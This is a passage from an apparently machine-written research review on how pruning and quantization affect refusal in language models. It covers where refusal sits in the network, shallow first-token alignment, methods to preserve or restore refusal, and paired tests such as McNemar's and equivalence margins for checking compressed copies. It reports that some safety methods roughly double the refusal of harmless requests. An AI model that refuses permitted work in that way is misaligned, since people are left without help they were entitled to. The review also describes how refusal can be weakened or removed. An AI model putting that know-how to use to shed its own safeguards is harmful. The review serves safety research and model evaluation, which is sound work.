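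Pruning rules that take refusal into account seem to preserve it better. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama 2 7B Chat had a refusal rate of 57% with such a rule, compared with 38% for an ordinary rule that removed the same share of the model. Random removal gave 32%, only slightly worse than the ordinary rule.

Like the data used to score which parts of a model to prune, the data used to retrain it afterward can lack safety examples. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Qwen model without such examples, it refused only about half as many unsafe requests as the original model.

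### Refusal in a small part of the network

Small, targeted changes to a model can weaken refusal, which suggests that refusal depends on some parts of the model more than others. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari looked for the parts that matter by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters.

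The largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. Copying all the safety-trained model's feed-forward weights into the partner made it refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. But judging by the model's dimensions, it has about seven times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the result doesn't show that a typical feed-forward weight matters more for refusal. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused over-refusal, with the partner declining 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

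Zong and colleagues next copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered both pairs of models and three sets of prompts. Two of those results are weaker evidence, because layers 8 to 11 only tied for the most refusals and the tie was broken by a count of other safe replies. On the 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, and the next best block produced 11. Copying the second half of the network, which doesn't include layers 8 to 11, produced 44, compared with 24 for the first half.

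The blocks also affected one another. Layers 16 to 19 produced at most 7 refusals by themselves, but together with layers 8 to 11 they produced 29, well above the sum of their separate counts. Adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered refusals from 64 to 61. This drop could be chance, since the model picked its words partly at random, but refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on combinations of layers, and the middle layers seem to contribute somewhat more than their share.

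*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives an informal argument for why it would matter if refusal were concentrated in a few layers. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score passes a threshold. If the score depends on one layer, most harmful requests may score above the threshold by a similar margin, so an error large enough to cancel one refusal will cancel most. If many layers contribute, the margins should vary more, and refusals should disappear gradually as the error grows.

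### Evidence that refusal is spread out

A March 2026 study points the other way. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.6 13B, which answers questions about images. They divided the model into 81 components: the attention and feed-forward parts of its 40 layers, plus the projector that connects the image encoder to the language model. They picked out the 30 that seemed most important for refusal and used Wanda to remove half the weights in those components only. They then tested the model on 420 harmful inputs:

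| Where they removed half the weights | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 "safety-critical" components | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random components (average of ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 components | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

Pruning the supposedly safety-critical components did no more harm than pruning random ones. The refusal rate also fell by about 0.22 percentage points per component for both the 30 selected components and the other 51, as we would expect if refusal were spread evenly among them.

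This doesn't directly contradict the transplant experiments, because Zong and colleagues tested which weights could add refusal to a model that lacked it, and a component can help produce refusal without being essential to it. Wanda also keeps the highest-scoring half of each component's weights, so a pruned component may still work mostly as before. LLaVA refused only 39% of harmful inputs to begin with, and stronger safety training might have distributed refusal differently across its components.

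### A signal that survives while refusals are lost

Earlier researchers linked refusal to a single direction inside the model, a pattern in its internal numbers that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili found that such a direction still controlled refusal in all the compressed models they tested. Quantization barely changed the direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. They conclude that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does.

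Chhabra and Khalili's own results fit this explanation poorly. In both models, pruning with harmful requests as scoring data moved the direction further than pruning with ordinary instructions, yet it preserved refusals better under attack. In Llama 2, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.35 with harmful requests and 0.54 with ordinary instructions. Some of the apparent movement may also come from the measurement, because they used the layer and token position that worked best in each model, and the similarity was lowest where both had changed. Refusals can also fall when the direction barely moves. Kadadekar found similarities above 0.97 in quantized models whose refusal rates had dropped by up to 68 points.

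### The first few words of a reply

A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also found that the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models differed from those of their base models far more in the first few tokens of a harmful reply than later on.

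Qi and colleagues also tested how much those first words matter in base Llama 2, which had no safety training. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from its training text how a sentence with that opening usually continues. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening, and they argue that little in the training pushes the model to change more. People rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to help and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

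If compression makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "I" as the first word, the whole reply can change from a refusal to compliance. But a multiple-choice answer can also depend on one token, so this alone can't explain why refusals change when test scores don't. The original model would also have to be only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply, or the changes would have to go mostly in one direction. Some evidence supports the first possibility. Kaya cites work in which the refusals lost under 4-bit quantization were the weakest ones in the original model.

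Kaya's own results support the explanation for Llama-3.2-3B but not for Qwen2.5-3B. When no opening was supplied, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. When both versions had to begin with "Sure, here is", the difference was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-3B, a difference appeared only when the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were supplied. The 4-bit copy then went on to produce harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original, so something beyond the first words must have changed.

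*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harmful content grow clearer as a harmful reply continues, even though the model doesn't act on them. Safety training can also affect later parts of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on examples in stages had 2.7 times the effect of standard training against unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100.

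### General damage

Refusing well takes several abilities, including understanding the request and writing a coherent reply. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that compressed models keep broad knowledge better than abilities that are fine-grained, rarely needed or dependent on context. Refusal might be another ability of this kind, and its loss would then be part of the same pattern.

The results for LLaVA-1.6 show what general damage looks like. These are the replies after Elluru and colleagues compressed the whole model:

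| Compression | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Removing half the weights lowered refusals by 17 points, but harmful replies also fell, and incoherent text replaced both. Quantization lowered refusals by about 5 points, and most of the lost refusals became coherent harmful replies. The effects of light pruning were closer to those of quantization than to those of heavy pruning, so the amount of damage may matter as much as the method.

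General damage is also consistent with reasoning models trying but failing to answer jailbreaks after cache compression, but not with Kaya's results. Among the 4-bit formats that produced usable copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the one that most reduced the model's ability to predict the original's text had almost no effect on its harmful replies, while formats that did less general damage increased them by 4 to 8 points.

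### Errors that push refusal either way

Kaya also tested whether any error as large as 4-bit rounding would change refusal. One set of copies had the real rounding errors, and six others had shuffled or random errors of the same size. The real errors raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies by 6.2 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 10.3 points. The six artificial errors produced average changes of only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, although individual ones changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse both shifts, though neither reversal was statistically significant by itself.

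Rounding therefore weakened or strengthened refusal in these two models depending on the particular set of errors, with no general tendency to weaken it. This helps explain why studies of different compressed copies disagree.

This experiment also suggests that part of the gap between refusal and ability comes from how researchers measure them. Halved rounding errors still lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, more than half the full effect, but the loss in predicting the original model's replies fell to about an eighth, from 0.038 to 0.005 nats per token. The original model predicts its own replies about as well as any model could, so small errors barely change that score. The refusal rate isn't at such an optimum, so it can change roughly in proportion to the error.

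Compression can also increase refusals by damaging weights used for something other than refusing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that producing harmful text relies on a small set of weights, largely separate from those for refusing and for recognising harm. Removing about 0.001% or less of a model's weights made its replies to jailbreaks much less harmful and left most other abilities nearly intact. The models also began to refuse harmless requests, so some of these weights apparently suppress refusal.

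If ordinary compression happened to damage such weights, a model would refuse more without getting better at recognising harm, as the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B did. But Orgad and colleagues chose the weights deliberately, and removing a random set of similar weights did not have the same effect. They did not test whether ordinary pruning or quantization damages the weights they chose.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

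The explanations make different predictions, so one could test them by pruning the same chat model in several ways. Each comparison below would change one thing:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring data | Add harmful requests and refusals to the scoring data, or add the same amount of other chat text | Only the harmful requests preserve refusals |
| A small part of the network | Protect the middle feed-forward layers from pruning, or protect equally large layers elsewhere | Protecting the middle layers preserves more refusals at the same level of ability |
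| The first few words | Prune a model with standard safety training and one whose training reaches further into the reply | The second model keeps more refusals, and most losses in the first begin with a changed opening |
| General damage | Prune by score, or remove random units until ability falls by the same amount | Refusals fall equally, and incoherent replies replace many of them |

Each version would need several pruned copies, because a single random error moved refusal by several points in Kaya's tests. The labels would have to distinguish refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text. The comparison would also have to come before recovery training, because that training can restore or remove refusals depending on its examples.

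## How can behaviour be preserved, and how can one check that it was?

Engineers can protect a behaviour by including it in the data or loss that guides compression, by strengthening it beforehand, or by restoring it afterwards. These methods often work in part, but some reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers who designed the methods produced nearly all the evidence for them, mostly on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Anyone who relies on a compressed copy therefore needs to run it and the original on the same inputs and compare the results case by case.

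### Choosing what to remove

The simplest remedy is to add examples of the behaviour to the scoring data. In Chhabra and Khalili's pruned models, this prevented most of the loss of refusals under attack. Adding uncertain questions to preserve a model's uncertainty had more mixed results.

Scoring data that protects one ability can fail to protect another. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems as scoring data, pruned models reasoned better, but a quantized model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 79.6% to 54.6%. The best scoring data also depends on how many weights one removes. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that ordinary web text failed to preserve coding ability with 60% of the weights removed, although it had done so fairly well at moderate pruning levels in earlier work.

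Another option is to change the loss, as robust-loss pruning does for adversarial inputs. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, did this for a quantizer that stores both weights and activations in 4 bits. Before rounding, the quantizer rescales and rotates the numbers in each layer, which makes them easier to round and would cancel out at full precision. The researchers choose these adjustments to minimize

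loss = KL(p_chat ‖ p_copy) − α KL(p_base ‖ p_copy)

Here p_chat comes from the chat model, p_base comes from the same model before it learned to follow instructions and refuse, and α is 0.75. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model, but only on the 500 tokens where the two models differ most. The method needs only 128 passages of Wikipedia text and no harmful requests.

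On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% and its base model 50.3%. The best existing 4-bit method scored 57.5%, and the new loss raised this to 60.1%. The gains were only 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The new loss added little processing time, taking about 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B compared with 22.

However, a model can answer questions about safety correctly and still comply with a harmful request, and these tests did not count refusals. The formula could also favour a copy that refuses more readily than the original. Suppose a reply can open with only two words, one of which begins a refusal. If the chat model gives that word a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2, a copy that matches the chat model exactly would have a loss of −1.02, but a copy that gives it 0.95 would have a lower loss, −1.41. A test of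 over-refusal would therefore be especially useful.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* describes a method that chooses which channels to keep for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead, records how active each channel is, and compares this pattern with stored patterns for harmful and harmless prompts. If the input looks more like the harmful ones, the method reserves places among the kept channels for those that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It fills the remaining places using an ordinary importance score.

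With 30% of channels removed, the method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's refusal rate by half, but Gemma 3 12B's by only 13% in relative terms. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for how often the pruned Llama model wrongly accepted a prompt. The method lowered this rate from 35.3% to 21.6% according to the text, but from 31.3% to 25.4% according to the results table.

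The method saves computation but not memory, because any channel may be needed for the next batch. It also depends on recognising harmful requests. The test prompts came from the same collection as the prompts used to build the stored patterns, so the method might miss a new style of jailbreak.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, tried to preserve signals of truthfulness by pruning some layers less than others. They gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements, measured how well each layer's activity separated the two, and found the clearest separation around layers 10 to 15. Their first version pruned the layers with the clearest separation less than the rest, but this worked worse than pruning every layer equally, apparently because it removed too many important weights from the early layers. For the first ten layers, their second version used an existing rule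 that protects layers with many unusually important weights.

When the second version removed half the weights, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones with 88% accuracy. This would help someone build a lie detector for the pruned model, but it doesn't mean that the model's own answers are true. Fu and colleagues also report better scores on TruthfulQA, but that test was not independent because they had made part of their scoring data from its questions and correct answers. They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and removed only individual weights.

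### Strengthening refusal before compression

If refusal depends on a small part of the network, one could spread it more widely before compression. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried this in *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026). They identified the feed-forward channels on which refusal depended most, then switched them off a few at a time while training the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, so the model had to learn to refuse using other channels. After training, they switched the original channels back on so that both sets would support refusal.

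The tests covered four models with two to eight billion parameters and included deliberate attempts to remove refusal. After one such attempt, the ordinary models' replies scored 0.71 to 0.81 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the strengthened models' replies scored 0.11 to 0.33. The average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak also fell, from 42–69% to 13–33%. The training used only 2,000 examples. The strengthened models refused at most 4% of 100 harmless prompts, although their training had included 150 other prompts from the same test.

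The tests did not include ordinary pruning or quantization. Spare channels should help if compression destroys only some of the channels that support refusal. They may help less against quantization, which changes every weight slightly and so would affect all of these channels at once.

### Removing weights linked to harmful replies

Pruning can be a safety measure. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe replies from a model and compared how strongly each weight contributed to the two kinds. They removed weights that contributed much more to unsafe replies than to safe ones, working on one component at a time and recalculating these contributions after each step. They stopped after removing about 3% of the weights.

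These are the results before and after pruning, with usefulness graded out of ten on MT-Bench:

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

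Unsafe replies became rare, but over-refusal about doubled in both versions of Mistral 7B, and every model became less useful. The loss of usefulness, which Si and colleagues call minimal, was larger than the loss Dutta and colleagues measured on the same test after quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits. Adding safety instructions to every prompt eliminated unsafe replies from Mistral 7B, but the model then refused 59.7% of harmless requests and took about three times as long to reply.

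Removing 3% of scattered weights doesn't make a model noticeably smaller or faster. The result for the 8-bit model matters more here because it shows that engineers can apply the method to an already compressed model. A faster version of the search took 455 seconds.

The rise in over-refusal may be hard to avoid. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights linked to harmful output, larger reductions in harm tended to come with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66). In some models, replies became less harmful even when the researchers disabled refusal, but in others the benefit disappeared. So part of the reduction in harm can come from making the model more cautious in general.

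### Repairing the compressed model

In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) repair a pruned model by restoring a few of the removed weights. They removed half the individual weights from six models that answer questions about images, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They then identified the attention heads that most affected replies to harmful requests. Within those heads, they restored the removed weights that scored highly on examples of refusal and reasonably well on ordinary examples. They restored fewer than two of every 10,000 removed weights.

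The original Qwen2.5-VL gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of harmful requests. These are the shares after pruning by three different scores, and after the repair:

| Pruning score | After pruning | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Wanda | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| SparseGPT | 3.1% | 2.7% |

SNIP scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign, so it is a version of the Taylor criterion for individual weights. Pruning with SNIP more than tripled the rate of unsafe replies, though it did less harm than Wanda. This result does not test the removal of whole channels.

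The repair usually recovered 14% to 49% of the lost safety, though it recovered all of it in one model that had lost little. Ability scores hardly changed in most cases, but the tests did not measure over-refusal.

Recovery training can restore more because it changes many more weights. A common approach is to have the original model write the training answers so that the copy learns to imitate it. Dhoka and colleagues kept these answers only if they passed a check, such as having the right final number in a maths problem. They describe no such check for refusals, so the copy could also learn the original's mistaken ones. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after a million tokens of training, with the approximate figures worked out from the published safety scores:

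| Version | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Equal training on every skill | about 99% | 59% |
| More training on skills with more damage | about 68% | 9% |
| No safety examples | 50% | 6% |

Pruning had lowered the combined safety score less than most other scores, so training more on the damaged skills meant using fewer safety examples. The resulting model had the highest safety score of the four, even though it refused far fewer unsafe requests than the original. Removing the original's mistaken refusals from the training answers instead would make the copy less faithful, but probably more useful.

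*ReCal* (2026), which presents a distillation method for structurally pruned models, likewise warns that the recovered models keep failures from both pruning and the original model. Imitating the original model also takes a lot of training if the damage is severe, as Shrestha and colleagues found with a half-depth model.

### Comparing the copy with the original

Since none of these methods guarantees that a behaviour survives, the compressed copy needs its own tests. Suppose an original model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests and its compressed copy refuses 940. Comparing the replies to each request might give these counts:

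| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 930 | 40 |
| Original answers | 10 | 20 |

McNemar's test, a statistical test from 1947, uses only the 50 requests on which the models disagree. If compression had no tendency to weaken or strengthen refusal, lost and gained refusals should be about equally common. With b refusals lost and c gained, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18

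Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 18 is strong evidence that the copy refuses less. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 40 heads in 50 tosses is about 1 in 84,000.

The two totals alone would not be enough to calculate the statistic. For the same net loss of 30 refusals, the statistic would be 30 if the copy had lost 30 and gained none, but 10 if it had lost 60 and gained 30.

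Pairing the results also makes small changes easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues consider two models that each get about half the questions right and differ on 10% of them. Treating their scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In a real example, quantizing the attention calculations and the key-value cache of Llama-3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, while treating the scores as independent would have made the drop look like noise.

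Some answers change even without compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware or on which other requests the model is processing. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to treating every flip as damage. Running the original twice gives a baseline for this noise. If the two runs disagree on 20 of the 1,000 requests, up to about 20 of the copy's 50 changes could be noise. But noise should cause as many gains as losses, so it would not explain a split of 40 to 10.

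The two models must also be tested with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. In one experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changing the rule for finding the final answer in the same model-written text raised the maths score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

A full comparison would cover several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Inputs for both models | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
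| Answers | Tasks close to the intended use | Right answers lost and gained, and changes between wrong answers |
| Confidence | Labelled examples not used in training | ECE and AUROC, before and after fitting a new temperature to the copy |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Corrupted examples and examples from new settings | Accuracy for each kind of change, as well as the average |
| Adversarial inputs | Inputs altered by a strong attack on each model | Robust accuracy |
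| Groups | The same tasks, separated by group | Each kind of error, as a difference and as a ratio |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, both plain and as jailbreaks | Refusals lost and gained, with harmful and useless replies counted separately |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound risky | Refusals lost and gained |

The original and compressed models should be tested on identical inputs, except in adversarial tests. The change to an input that most harms the original may not be the one that most harms the compressed model, so the attack should be run separately on each model, starting from the same examples.

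If a group has only four changed answers, the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, because four losses and no gains would happen by chance one time in 16. Five losses and no gains would happen one time in 32, which meets the threshold. Someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if compression has affected none of them.

These tests should use the exact copy that people will run, after any recovery training, because even copies made by the same method can differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compared two 4-bit quantizers on eight combinations of model and test. In five of them, which quantizer did better depended on the random sample of scoring data.

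### How many cases are enough?

A compressed model can pass every case in a small test and still fail many times in use. Suppose it refuses all of 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 such requests might answer 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

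This calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. People who want harmful answers will keep rewording their requests until one works, so the real failure rate could be much higher.

Failing to find a difference is also not the same as showing that two models are equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the August 2026 audit and statistical toolkit, recommends choosing a margin m in advance, such as 2 percentage points. One can then claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. If the models really are equally accurate, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

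n = (2.486 / m)² × d

where d is the share of cases on which one model is right and the other wrong. On MMLU, d is typically 14%, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,160 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs only about 750 for a margin of 2 points because fewer results change, with d at 4.8%. If the researchers treated the two models' results as independent, MMLU would need about 7,700.

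The same method works for refusals. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, 5% of decisions changed, so a test with a margin of 2 points needs about 770 requests, and this one was large enough. However, the 90% interval for the fall in refusals runs from roughly 1.8 to 4.2 points, so the copy does not qualify as equivalent. A margin of 2 points may also be too generous for safety. The original answered 3% of the harmful requests, so a copy that answered nearly 5% would be within the margin but give almost two thirds more harmful answers.

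The toolkit draws on 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but 12% of individual results switched between right and wrong. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but individual results still changed in 128 of them. In 69% of the comparisons from an archive of older models and 78% of those from a newer set, the results neither established equivalence within 2 points nor showed a significant difference.

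The audit examined 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. None stated in advance what margin of difference would count as equivalent. None came with the individual results for the tasks in question, though three sources had published such results for other tasks. Five could not be assessed numerically.

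Ten of the remaining 11 tests had enough questions for a margin of 2 points, and the verdict on the eleventh depended on an estimate of how many answers had changed. The main problem was therefore that outsiders could not check the claims. The audit does not conclude that any of them is false, and sixteen claims are too few to describe the whole field.

The audit covered accuracy claims and did not examine whether developers publish safety tests of their own compressed releases. Its recommendations, which would also suit such tests, are to state a margin, run the paired test, report how many individual results changed, compare the number of cases with the number required, and publish the individual results. For a test of a few thousand questions, those results would fit in a few megabytes.
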